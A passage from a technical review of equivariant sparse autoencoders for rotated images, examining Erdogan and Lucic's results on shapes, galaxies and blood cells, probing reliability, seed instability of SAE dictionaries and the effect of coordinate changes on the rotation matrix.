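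The design therefore suits pictures of a single object, such as a galaxy or a blood cell, better than street scenes. Even for these pictures, it works best for features of the whole object. The outline of a round cell still contains curves at every angle after the picture is turned to its canonical orientation, so at a layer that describes small patches, the SAE would still need separate latents for those curves.

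Jin and colleagues split the code into a part that rotates and a part that doesn't, so their method can represent an object that turns against a fixed background, such as an aeroplane in front of a still sky. The method requires a known rotation between the two training images.

Someone also has to choose a canonical version of each picture. Pictures with a horizon can consistently be turned upright, but galaxies and cells have no natural upright position. If the choice is arbitrary for each picture, the same feature may appear at several angles across the canonical inputs. In the example with the horizon and the pole, picking one of the four versions of each picture at random would bring back all six directions. The losses wouldn't merge these directions, because they connect only pictures in the same orbit. The autoencoder of Winter and colleagues can instead learn canonical orientations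 that are easy to decode.

Erdogan and Lucic use a fixed canonical input for each orbit in their main experiments. To test how much this choice matters, they repeated an experiment on artificial data, choosing the canonical version of each feature at random for each of five runs. The equivariant SAEs did slightly worse and their results varied more. They attribute this to random versions of different features being less nearly perpendicular, which makes the features harder to separate. But each feature still seems to have had only one canonical direction within a run, so the test doesn't cover data in which the same feature appears at several angles among the canonical inputs.

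## What equivariant sparse autoencoders found in shapes, galaxies and blood cells

Erdogan and Lucic tested their design on artificial vectors with known features and on the activations of five networks. Three networks processed images of simple shapes, one processed images of galaxies and one processed images of blood cells. Probes were usually more accurate with equivariant SAEs than with ordinary ones. How much of this improvement comes from symmetry depends on what information the probes received and which simpler methods the experiments left out.

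### How much of the change M predicts

The design relies on one matrix M to predict how a quarter turn changes the activations. The table compares the R-squared of the learned M with that of the identity baseline, which predicts no change.

| Network | Pictures | Identity baseline | Learned M | Share of the baseline's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional autoencoder | Shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
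| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | Shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt trained on galaxies | Galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| DinoBloom | Blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The last column follows from the other two:

share removed = (R²(M) − R²(I)) / (1 − R²(I))

For the galaxy network this is 0.034 / 0.092, or 37%.

Erdogan and Lucic cite the fact that M explains more than 97% of the variance in all three shape networks as support for their hypothesis that the change in activations is linear. The convolutional autoencoder supports it strongly, because rotation changes its activations a great deal and M predicts nearly all of the change. But they trained this network themselves on pictures at all four angles, so its training favored treating the angles alike. In the ImageNet transformer, predicting no change already explains 0.950 of the variance, and M removes about three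 fifths of the remaining error. In the galaxy and blood-cell networks, more than half of the baseline's error remains, so a linear map captures part of the change, but "largely linear" would be too strong.

Even the gains of 37% and 48% need careful interpretation, because a matrix can predict better than the identity without tracking the rotation. If the activations before and after a turn were unrelated, always predicting each neuron's average would halve the squared error. Whether this matters here depends on whether the variance was measured over all neurons together or around each neuron's own average. Suppose one neuron averages 0, another averages 10, and each has a variance of about 1. Their combined variance is about 26, mostly because their averages differ, so the identity baseline could be high even if the activations changed a lot. If the variance was measured around each neuron's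 own average instead, the high baselines mean that activations change little, and pulling predictions towards the average could remove only about 2% of the error for galaxies and 6% for blood cells.

The error that M leaves may arise because the change is nonlinear, or because the original activations lack the information needed to predict it. Training a nonlinear predictor on the same pairs would help to tell these apart. Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026) ran this kind of test on other networks in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, using photographs of cars, birds and bedrooms. After a rotation or a mirror flip, they moved each activation vector to its new position in the grid, then compared one linear map, applied at every position, with three nonlinear predictors. The largest of these was a four-layer transformer that could use the whole grid.

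In ConvNeXt and SwinV2, two networks trained to classify photographs, the linear map was often nearly as good as the transformer. The gap between them generally shrank in deeper layers, whereas Lenc and Vedaldi had found AlexNet's deeper layers harder to transform. The results were less consistent for the vision transformer DINOv3. Krey and colleagues also compared the predicted change in the activations with the actual change, which avoids the problem of a high identity baseline. When the whole picture was changed, the predicted and actual changes in the activations agreed well in direction, but the linear map and the transformer both predicted too narrow a range of sizes.

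The same method could predict the effect of painting a car blue or turning on its headlights. These edits don't form a group, because painting the car blue a second time changes nothing and can't restore its original colour. A good linear fit therefore doesn't establish that the activations carry a group representation. The matrices must also combine in the same way as the transformations, so that applying the quarter-turn matrix four times restores the original activations.

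Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) report a less favourable result in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, where they fitted linear maps to DINOv2, the kind of transformer on which DinoBloom is based. For a 90-degree rotation in the image plane, R-squared was about 0.45, and only 0.20 when the map had to preserve lengths. These scores aren't directly comparable with DinoBloom's 0.883, because R-squared depends on how much the test pictures differ. Blood cells also have no upright position, so a network trained on them is more likely to learn to treat all angles alike. The drop to 0.20 still matters for equivariant SAEs, because an M that doesn't preserve lengths also distorts the SAE's errors.

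### Artificial features with a known answer

In the toy model, Erdogan and Lucic chose the features, so they could check directly whether an SAE found them. Each input is a vector of 16 numbers, the sum of the directions of the features present. There are N = 8, 16, 18 or 32 features, each present with probability 1/N, so an input contains one feature on average. A known matrix M rotates the features, and applying it four times returns them to their original directions.

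Since each feature has four versions, an ordinary SAE has 32 directions to recover in the easiest case and 128 in the hardest. The baselines for the equivariant SAE were group crosscoders, ordinary TopK SAEs and Archetypal SAEs, whose dictionary directions must be weighted averages of actual activation vectors. The ordinary and Archetypal SAEs came in a narrow size, with as many latents as the equivariant SAE, and a wide size with four times as many.

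*Feature recovery* is the average cosine similarity between dictionary directions and true features under the best one-to-one pairing. *Feature detection* measures how well a probe can tell whether a feature is present, using the latents whose average value differs most between inputs with and without it. The equivariant SAEs did better than the others on both measures as the number of features grew, with similar results for orbit sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

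The next table shows the latent loss, which compares the codes of an input and its rotated copy. Each value is an average over five runs in which the canonical version of each feature was chosen at random.

| Features | Recovery | Detection with one latent (F1) | Detection with four latents (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
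| 32 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

With 32 features, the equivariant SAE's directions are still fairly close to the true ones, but a single latent detects a feature poorly. Across the five runs, the standard deviation of the one-latent F1 score was between 0.09 and 0.14 for the latent loss, and reached 0.19 for the canonical loss with 8 features.

The recovery score puts the narrow ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage. An equivariant SAE learns from its loss which version of each feature is canonical. A narrow ordinary SAE may learn the same feature at another angle, which counts as a miss because the score is based on the canonical direction. The wide SAEs are a fairer comparison because they have room for all four versions.

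The toy data also satisfy the hypothesis exactly, since one matrix moves every feature without changing its strength. The experiment shows that the method can exploit this structure where it exists, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether they have it.

### Probing for shapes

Each picture in the shapes experiment is 64 by 64 pixels and has one of eight shapes in each quadrant. Erdogan and Lucic trained a convolutional autoencoder and a fully connected one on these pictures, and used an ImageNet transformer without further training. They then defined 180 yes-or-no questions:

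- 8 ask whether a given shape is present anywhere.
- 28 ask whether it is present in a given orientation.
- 32 ask whether it is in a given quadrant.
- 112 ask about shape, quadrant and orientation together.

For each question, they kept between 1 and 16 latents, choosing those whose averages differed most between pictures with different answers. They rebuilt the activations from these latents alone. For the equivariant SAEs, they also applied the matrices that transform the rebuilt activations to match the picture's actual orientation. They then used an XGBoost probe, which combines 100 small decision trees, to answer the question from the resulting activations.

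The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the three networks, for SAEs with eight active latents per input. The equivariant SAE is again the version with the latent loss.

| Group, latents kept | Question | Narrow ordinary | Wide ordinary | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, 1 | Shape | 0.343 | 0.331 | 0.465 |
| C4, 1 | Orientation | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.465 |
| C4, 16 | Shape | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.868 |
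| C4, 16 | Orientation | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| C4, 16 | Position | 0.629 | 0.609 | 0.659 |
| C4, 16 | All three | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.731 |
| D4, 16 | Shape | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.859 |
| D4, 16 | Orientation | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.836 |
| D4, 16 | Position | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.599 |
| D4, 16 | All three | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.616 |

On the position questions under D4, the wide ordinary SAE scored 0.639, and none of the three equivariant versions exceeded 0.599. Among the 80 combinations of group, question, sparsity and number of latents kept, this is the only exception to Erdogan and Lucic's claim that their SAEs consistently do better on every task. The Archetypal SAEs mostly did worse than the ordinary ones.

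A probe that always predicts "yes" gives a reference point for the F1 scores. A given shape is absent from all four quadrants with probability (7/8)⁴, or 59%, so this probe has a precision of 0.41, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.59. With one latent, every SAE scored below this. The probes are optimized for accuracy, not F1, so they mostly predict "no" when they have little information. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the latent carried no information.

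Keeping the same number of latents for every SAE also favours the design that merges orientations. If an ordinary SAE has four latents for one shape at four angles, keeping only one of them misses most of the pictures that contain the shape. With eight active latents under C4, a wide ordinary SAE that keeps 16 latents beats an equivariant one that keeps 4 on all four kinds of question, including shape (0.829 to 0.752). With four active latents, the equivariant SAE does better on all four, even though it still keeps 4 latents against 16. Comparing equal numbers is reasonable for someone who has to interpret each latent, but it is a weaker measure of how much information the whole dictionary holds.

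### What the rotation index gives away

With one latent kept, the equivariant SAE scores 0.465 on both shape and orientation under C4, even though its latents are trained to be invariant. The orientation information presumably comes from the rotation index p, which reaches the probe through the power of M.

How much p helps a probe depends on how the pictures were made. The examples that Erdogan and Lucic describe as canonical suggest that the shapes start in a standard orientation and then turn together with the whole picture. The share of negative examples they report, 87 to 89% for the orientation and position questions, fits this. If so, p alone determines the orientation of every shape. A probe given only p could answer "yes" whenever p matched the orientation in question. It would find every positive example, and 41% of its "yes" answers would be correct, for an F1 of 0.59.

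This reading also makes a sharper prediction. Once p is known, asking whether a shape is present in a given orientation is the same as asking whether it is present at all, so the two scores should be about equal. Under C4, they are for the equivariant SAE at every number of latents:

| Latents kept | Equivariant, shape | Equivariant, orientation | Narrow ordinary, shape | Narrow ordinary, orientation |
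|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.343 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.643 | 0.517 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 0.752 | 0.765 | 0.664 | 0.551 |
| 8 | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.747 |
| 16 | 0.868 | 0.889 | 0.824 | 0.806 |

The ordinary SAEs have to encode orientation in their latents, and their orientation scores are lower than their shape scores. Suppose adding p to their probes' inputs raised their orientation scores to the level of their shape scores. With one latent under C4, the equivariant SAE's lead over the narrow ordinary SAE on orientation would shrink from 0.38 to about 0.12. With 16 latents under D4, its lead of 0.28 over the wide one would become a deficit of about 0.01. These are estimates that could be tested by rerunning the probes with p added, but they suggest that most of the largest gains in the experiment come from information that only the equivariant SAEs' probes received.

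For position, by contrast, p alone doesn't help a probe, because it doesn't indicate where a triangle is. But the equivariant SAE still needs p. An invariant latent may encode that the triangle was at the top left of the canonical picture, and finding where that corner is now requires p. The gain on position therefore comes partly from a good code for the canonical picture and partly from using p to rotate it. In their earlier workshop paper, Erdogan and Lucic also probed the latents without using p. As they expected, scores fell on questions whose answers change under rotation.

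### Galaxies, blood cells and the value of invariance

The shape questions and all the labels in the two scientific datasets don't have this problem, because rotating an image doesn't change the answer. GalaxyMNIST has four classes of galaxy, and MLL23 has 18 classes of blood cell. For galaxies, Erdogan and Lucic used the middle layer of a ConvNeXt network trained on a million galaxy images and then on another 170,000. For cells, they used the single activation vector that summarises the whole image in DinoBloom, a model trained on more than 380,000 images from 13 datasets. The SAEs had 8, 16 or 32 active latents, and the probes were logistic regressions.

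The equivariant SAEs again gave more accurate probes than the baselines but reconstructed the activations less well. The training loss that worked best on galaxies was not the one that worked best on cells.

This result is good evidence that training for invariance helps predict invariant labels, but it isn't evidence for the linear hypothesis, because the SAE trains separately from M. Both kinds of SAE trained on rotated and flipped pictures, but the ordinary SAEs' loss didn't include information about which pictures showed the same object. The equivariant SAEs had this information for every pair.

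A simpler way to use the same information is to average over rotations. None of the five baselines does this, although the workshop paper lists averaging over the orbit as a straightforward way to obtain exact invariance. Averaging the latents of an ordinary SAE preserves much more than averaging the activations. In the earlier example with four edge detectors, a horizon of strength 3 and a pole of strength 2 gave activations (3, 2, 0, 2). Averaging these over the four rotations gives 1.75 in every position, which preserves only the total edge strength. In the SAE, the four horizon latents take the value 3 in turn, so each averages 0.75, and the two pole latents each average 1. A logistic probe could recover both strengths from these averages without any invariance training.

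This baseline would require running the network four times per picture for C4, or eight times for D4, and the ordinary SAE would still have separate latents for each angle. The equivariant SAE would remain faster and have fewer latents to interpret, but it is unknown whether it would still be more accurate. Part of its lead in accuracy may come from treating a rotated cell as the same cell, which a few lines of code could add to any SAE.

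### Does better reconstruction mean worse features?

Erdogan and Lucic argue from the worse reconstruction and better probes that reconstruction quality can be inversely related to how useful the features are, and they warn against using it as the main measure. They suspect that ordinary SAEs in the toy model learn directions that match no true feature but help to reconstruct many different inputs.

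The results on shapes don't all follow this pattern. On the two small autoencoders, the equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the ordinary ones and also gave better probes. M is almost exact for the convolutional autoencoder, so it adds hardly any error there, but it adds more in the other networks. Even if an SAE reconstructed the canonical activations perfectly, M would still miss 5.8% of the variance for galaxies and 11.7% for blood cells, a minimum error that ordinary SAEs don't have. An imperfect M can therefore make reconstruction worse, however good the features are.

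The errors in the toy model may have another cause. With randomly chosen canonical inputs, the equivariant SAEs' errors were between 0.093 and 0.098 for every loss and every number of features. An input contains one feature of length 1 on average, so its average squared length is about 1. If the error is averaged over the 16 coordinates, an SAE that always output zero would have an error of about 1/16, or 0.063, which is lower than all of theirs.

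Now suppose that an SAE rebuilds the canonical input perfectly, but the score compares its output with the rotated input without applying M first. A quarter of the inputs are canonical already and have no error. For the rest, if a feature is perpendicular to its rotated copies, the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The average error is

3/4 × 2 / 16 = 0.094

which is almost exactly what the experiment found. Erdogan and Lucic also describe reconstruction quality as the error "between SAE inputs and outputs", and the output of their SAE is the canonical version. The match could be a coincidence, and if the errors are sums over the coordinates, 0.094 is a good reconstruction. But if this reading is right, the poor reconstruction in the toy model comes from leaving out M and has nothing to do with the features.

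Other work supports the weaker claim that reconstruction is a poor guide to usefulness. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* finds that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare how well SAEs extract concepts, because each type of SAE is built on different assumptions about how concepts are structured. Equivariant and ordinary SAEs are an extreme example of this difference in assumptions.

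The most detailed test so far comes from astronomy and involves no symmetry. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied AION-1, which receives an image of the sky and a map of where a survey's software has detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels while leaving the image unchanged cut the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%. Kendiukhov then tried to repair the estimate by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and measured what fraction of the lost brightness returned.

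He built such vectors from 15 SAEs with between 2,048 and 32,768 latents. The vectors recovered between 26% and 75% of the loss, with a median of 52%, while a random vector of the same length recovered 13%. Subtracting the average activations with a misplaced map from the average with a correct one gave a vector that recovered 64%, a larger share than the vectors from 13 of the 15 SAEs. How well an SAE reconstructed activations didn't predict how much loss its vector recovered. The SAE with the best reconstruction recovered 53.5%, while the SAE that recovered the most loss had worse than average reconstruction and only 10.5% of its latents alive.

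Kendiukhov found no relationship, inverse or otherwise, between reconstruction and usefulness. He also found that changing only the random seed moved recovery by up to 18.4 percentage points, from 63.9% to 45.5% for SAEs of the same width and sparsity, so results from a few runs can be misleading. He measured control over a model's output, which a probe doesn't test, so the seed may matter less in the experiments on shapes and cells.

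### How reliable is probing?

Erdogan and Lucic chose probes as their main test on trained networks because of Chanin's (2026) audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which covers six common ways of scoring SAEs for language models. The most reliable was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets and tunes the probe's settings separately for each task. When Chanin repeated it on the same SAE with new seeds, accuracy with five latents varied so little that a difference of 0.008 between two single runs would be meaningful.

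He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. SAEs with better dictionaries mostly had higher probing scores, with rank correlations of 0.70 for probes on one latent, 0.76 for four and 0.49 for sixteen. The test was too easy with sixteen latents, where almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features even though the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

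Similar SAEs were much harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture with three seeds each, and when the probes used 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs far more clearly than any probing score did, but it may not measure what researchers care about. Probing scores are closer to what they want to measure but too noisy to detect small differences.

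By this standard, the gap between equivariant and ordinary SAEs on the shape questions is often large enough to be meaningful, but the differences between the three losses are not. With 16 latents under C4, the losses had shape scores of 0.869, 0.868 and 0.872, each with a reported uncertainty of about 0.015. The change of winner between galaxies and blood cells may just be noise. The 180 shape questions are a narrower test than Chanin's 113 datasets because they all concern the same eight shapes and the probes used one fixed setting.

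Comparing SAEs with each other doesn't show whether the task needs an SAE. Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge that probes on the original activations often do better than probes on any of their SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 text datasets and activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from standard probes alone and then with SAE probes added. When SAE probes were included, they picked one for 14 of the datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

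Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They found no meaningful improvement in any of these cases, and plain logistic regression did better when the test examples differed from the training ones. Unlike their SAEs, an equivariant SAE has the data's rotational symmetry built in, so a classifier using its features would not have to learn each class at every angle. This could help substantially when only a few cells are labelled. A fair test would compare it with a probe on the original activations, trained on rotated copies of the same few cells.

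## How far symmetry settles which features are found

Erdogan and Lucic designed equivariant SAEs partly because very different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. Merging the orientations of each feature removes one source of ambiguity, but others remain.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

In the earlier example of four edge detectors, a horizon has direction h = (1, 0, 0, 0) and a pole has direction p = (0, 1, 0, 1). Suppose most pictures contain neither, some contain only a horizon, some contain both, and none contain only a pole, with every horizon and pole at strength 1. A dictionary with h and p reconstructs all the activations exactly, but so does a dictionary with h and h + p = (1, 1, 0, 1). In the second dictionary, the latents mean "horizon without a pole" and "horizon with a pole".

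Sparsity favours the second dictionary, h and h + p, because it needs only one latent per picture. If the L1 penalty multiplies each latent by the length of its direction, the penalty for a picture with both objects is 1 + √2 (about 2.41) with h and p, but √3 (about 1.73) with h and h + p. An SAE would therefore tend to learn the mixture even if the network treated poles as a separate feature.

### Training runs that disagree

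The features that real SAEs find also depend on their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched the same two latents with a similarity above 0.7. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%.

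Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

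Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the many local minima of the loss. Agreement fell when they added latents or let more latents be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that the number of active latents strongly affects stability. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

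A matching score can also overstate agreement. If two SAEs each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, every decoder direction in one lies within 22.5 degrees of a direction in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 even if the two runs placed their latents at unrelated angles. In such a case, the runs reliably share the plane of the circle. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes this pattern in trained SAEs, where different seeds can recover the same subspace without the same individual features.

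*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting agreement across seeds alongside reconstruction error. Erdogan and Lucic average their scores over three seeds but don't report how similar the three dictionaries are. Since agreement falls as SAEs grow, merging rotated copies of features might raise it. Comparing the dictionaries Erdogan and Lucic have already trained would be an easy first test.

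### Archetypal SAEs

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) found the same instability in image networks. Its stability score is the average cosine similarity between the directions in two dictionaries, paired to match as closely as possible. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored 0.542. Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts recur and half are replaced by unrelated ones, but the SAEs would also score 0.542 if every direction moved by about 57 degrees.

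Their remedy is to build the dictionary from the data:

D = WC + Λ

Here each row of D is a dictionary direction. The rows of C are reference points, the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations. The entries in each row of W are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of the reference points. Λ is a small learned correction. Stability rose to 0.927, while the share of variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

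The directions also improved on a test with known answers, which matters because a stable dictionary can still be wrong. On activations for collages of four objects, the best single latent predicted whether an object was present with about 95% accuracy, compared with 82% for TopK.

Part of the stability may come from how the dictionary is initialized. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix, so each direction starts at a cluster centre. If different runs use the same centres in the same order, they start from the same dictionary, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random ones. Starting the TopK SAEs from those centres too would show how much the constraint contributes to stability.

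The constraint also allows features that mix orientations. If the data contain horizons at all four angles, the weighted averages include (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), halfway between a horizon facing up and one facing right. That may be one reason Archetypal SAEs did poorly on the shape questions.

### What an optimal dictionary looks like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, sets aside the training problems by assuming that a dictionary with an L1 penalty has reached at least a local minimum of the loss. He then derives conditions that its features must satisfy. One condition is that no feature is active only when another feature is active. The pole breaks this condition because it never appears without the horizon.

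For two features, the full condition compares the angle between their directions with the range of values each takes while the other is off. If each feature can still reach its extreme values while the other is off, the condition holds at any angle. Two features that are never off at the same time can fail the condition when their directions are close, because they explain similar data and an SAE can merge them with little increase in its loss. Features that switch on and off together can satisfy the condition even if they are highly correlated.

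The rule also applies to rotated pictures, though Dorrell doesn't discuss them. Suppose a network encodes both "a horizon at some angle" and "a horizon facing up". The second feature is active only when the first is, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both. An ordinary SAE may then learn one latent for each of the four angles and no general one. Finding only orientation-specific latents is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a general feature.

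Dorrell also shows that a wide enough dictionary gives every ray of data (the set of activation vectors that point in one direction) its own latent. The number of latents then reflects how varied the data is. Real SAEs met his conditions on their own training data but violated them more as the test data became less similar to it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about finding a network's true features. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features, that the feature directions are far enough apart to make the features recoverable, and that every combination of K features occurs with enough variation in strength. Under these assumptions, they prove that, apart from reorderings of the true dictionary, no dictionary of the same size can describe every activation with K features. Any smaller dictionary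 needs at least 2K features for some activations.

Their evidence comes from SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features found by SAEs with 4,000 latents had matches in all the larger SAEs. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew and came back at still larger sizes, which seems to contradict Dorrell's rule. The different losses may explain this. Dorrell penalises the total strength of the latents, whereas Peng and colleagues limit only how many are active, so a broad and a narrow feature can fire together without an extra penalty.

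Rotating whole pictures generally violates the theorem's assumption that features combine freely. If a horizon and a pole always turn together, a level horizon never occurs with a sideways pole. The theorem then gives no guarantee for a dictionary that contains each orientation separately. It could still apply to the canonical pictures, where each feature needs only one direction, if the features in those pictures combine freely. This supports the equivariant design, but real activations would also have to meet the theorem's other assumptions.

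A more practical approach is to change the SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) modifies the architecture and training of TopK SAEs to make the codes nearly unique, and reports better stability and lower reconstruction error.

### Turning the picture or changing the coordinates

A *coordinate change* replaces the activations ψ(x) with Aψ(x) for every picture x, where A is an invertible matrix. Unlike rotating a picture, this changes how the activations are described and leaves the network's input the same.

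Networks allow some coordinate changes without any effect on their output. Suppose the up detector ends in a ReLU. If we double its incoming weights and offset, and halve every weight that reads its output, the network computes exactly the same function. The activations at that layer, however, have changed by

```
        2  0  0  0
A   =   0  1  0  0
        0  0  1  0
        0  0  0  1
```

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about features is incomplete until it specifies which coordinate changes leave it true. They arrange the common choices in three nested groups:

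| Group | Allowed changes | What they preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible matrix, plus a constant shift | Straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces |
| Similarity | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Also angles between directions |
| Isometry | Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | Also lengths and distances |

A claim that holds under every affine change of coordinates is stronger than one that holds only under isometries. At minimum, a claim about the function a network computes must hold under every coordinate change that leaves the function unchanged. In a transformer's standard dot-product attention, we can multiply the query vectors by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key vectors, so cosine similarities among queries are properties of one particular set of weights. The same is true of cosine similarities among the ReLU activations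 above. Yao and his co-authors accept that someone may want to describe one particular set of weights, but then the result needs checking across seeds before anyone generalises it.

SAEs restrict the symmetries of the activations and the latents separately. Only isometries of the activations preserve the squared reconstruction error. For the latents, replacing the dictionary D with DB and the code z with B⁻¹z leaves the reconstruction unchanged for any invertible matrix B. A sparsity penalty on the individual latents reduces this freedom to *signed permutations*, which reorder the latents and reverse some of their signs. If the latents can't be negative, only reorderings remain.

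Researchers sometimes change the coordinates on purpose. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) recommends multiplying the activations by C^(−1/2) before training, where C is the average of ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ over the data. This *whitening* gives the activations the same average squared size in every direction. Whitening generally isn't an isometry, so it changes which reconstruction errors count most and can change which features the SAE learns.

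### What a coordinate change does to M

If the new activations are φ(x) = Aψ(x), then the definitions give

φ(gx) = Aψ(gx) = AMψ(x) = AMA⁻¹φ(x)

so M becomes AMA⁻¹. Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025), in *Equivariance by Contrast*, prove a related theorem for a method that learns an encoder and its transformation matrices together. Under their assumptions, the method recovers the true matrices R(g) only in the form LR(g)L⁻¹, where L is an unknown invertible matrix.

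The rest of this calculation is a derivation for the four edge detectors. Doubling the up detector turns the cyclic shift into

```
            0    0  0  2
AMA⁻¹   =   0.5  0  0  0
            0    1  0  0
            0    0  1  0
```

After the change of coordinates, M⁴ is still the identity, and M still has eigenvalues 1, −1, i and −i and trace 0. A change of coordinates always preserves eigenvalues and traces, so it also preserves the number of irreducible parts of each kind. For instance, the number of invariant dimensions is the average trace of I, M, M² and M³, which is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 in both coordinate systems.

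Cosine similarities may change. A corner with one edge facing up and one facing right has the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), and the table compares its four versions before and after the up detector doubles.

| Clockwise turn | Original direction | Cosine with next version | New direction | Cosine with next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0.32 |
| 90° | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.50 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.50 |
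| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.32 |
| 270° | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 0.80 |

The network's function hasn't changed, but the last quarter turn now seems to alter the feature much less than the first. Comparing the columns of D with those of MᵖD, as Erdogan and Lucic suggest, can still identify exact stabilisers in any coordinates. For example, the pole's direction returns to itself after a half turn in both coordinate systems. Intermediate similarities are meaningful only once the coordinates are fixed.

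R-squared has the same limitation. Suppose M predicts one neuron perfectly and does no better than the average on another, and both have a variance of 1. The pooled R-squared is 0.5. Tripling the second neuron's output raises its variance to 9 and lowers the pooled R-squared to 0.1. The scores for M and the identity baseline on galaxies and blood cells therefore depend on the coordinates in which Erdogan and Lucic measured them.

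How researchers fit M matters too. If the activations span the whole space, a change of coordinates A turns the least-squares matrix for a single quarter turn into exactly AMA⁻¹, even when the fit is poor. Erdogan and Lucic instead fit all the powers of M at once. When that fit is imperfect, the M that best fits all the powers together can depend on the coordinates, and so can its eigenvalues.

Whitening offers a natural choice of coordinates for symmetric data. If M is exact and every orientation is equally common, ψ(x) and Mψ(x) have the same C, so MCMᵀ = C. Provided that C is invertible, the matrix after whitening is M′ = C^(−1/2)MC^(1/2), and

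M′M′ᵀ = C^(−1/2) MCMᵀ C^(−1/2) = I

M′ therefore preserves lengths. In the example, if the data are horizons at all four angles, whitening undoes the doubling and restores the cyclic shift. Whitening could also be tried on DINOv2, where Lyu and colleagues found that length-preserving maps fit poorly. If the fit improved, the coordinates would be part of the explanation.

### The choice of canonical input

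Even with the coordinates fixed, equivariance doesn't determine which version of a feature goes into the dictionary. If we turn every canonical picture by 90 degrees, M maps each direction in D to a new one, while M and the latents stay the same. This gives four equally good dictionaries for the horizon and the pole.

More dictionaries are possible if the two objects never share a picture, because we can then choose their canonical versions separately. The horizon has four versions and the pole has two, so there are eight dictionaries. The two directions are perpendicular in some, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and 45 degrees apart in others, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The angle between two features in an equivariant dictionary can therefore result from the choice of canonical versions. This angle also affects how easily the SAE separates the features, which fits the slightly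 worse toy-model scores with random canonical versions.

The choice of canonical version also cannot always vary smoothly from picture to picture. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) cites a general proof of this by Dym and colleagues. For C4, suppose an edge facing up fades out while one facing right fades in, giving activations (1 − t, t, 0, 0) as t goes from 0 to 1. The first and last pictures are versions of each other and must have the same canonical input, so the rule must turn them by different amounts, and the amount must change somewhere in between. All four versions of every picture along the way are distinct, so the canonical activations jump where the amount changes. An SAE that outputs canonical activations has to reproduce that jump, and its errors are likely to be largest near it.

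### Changes that commute with M

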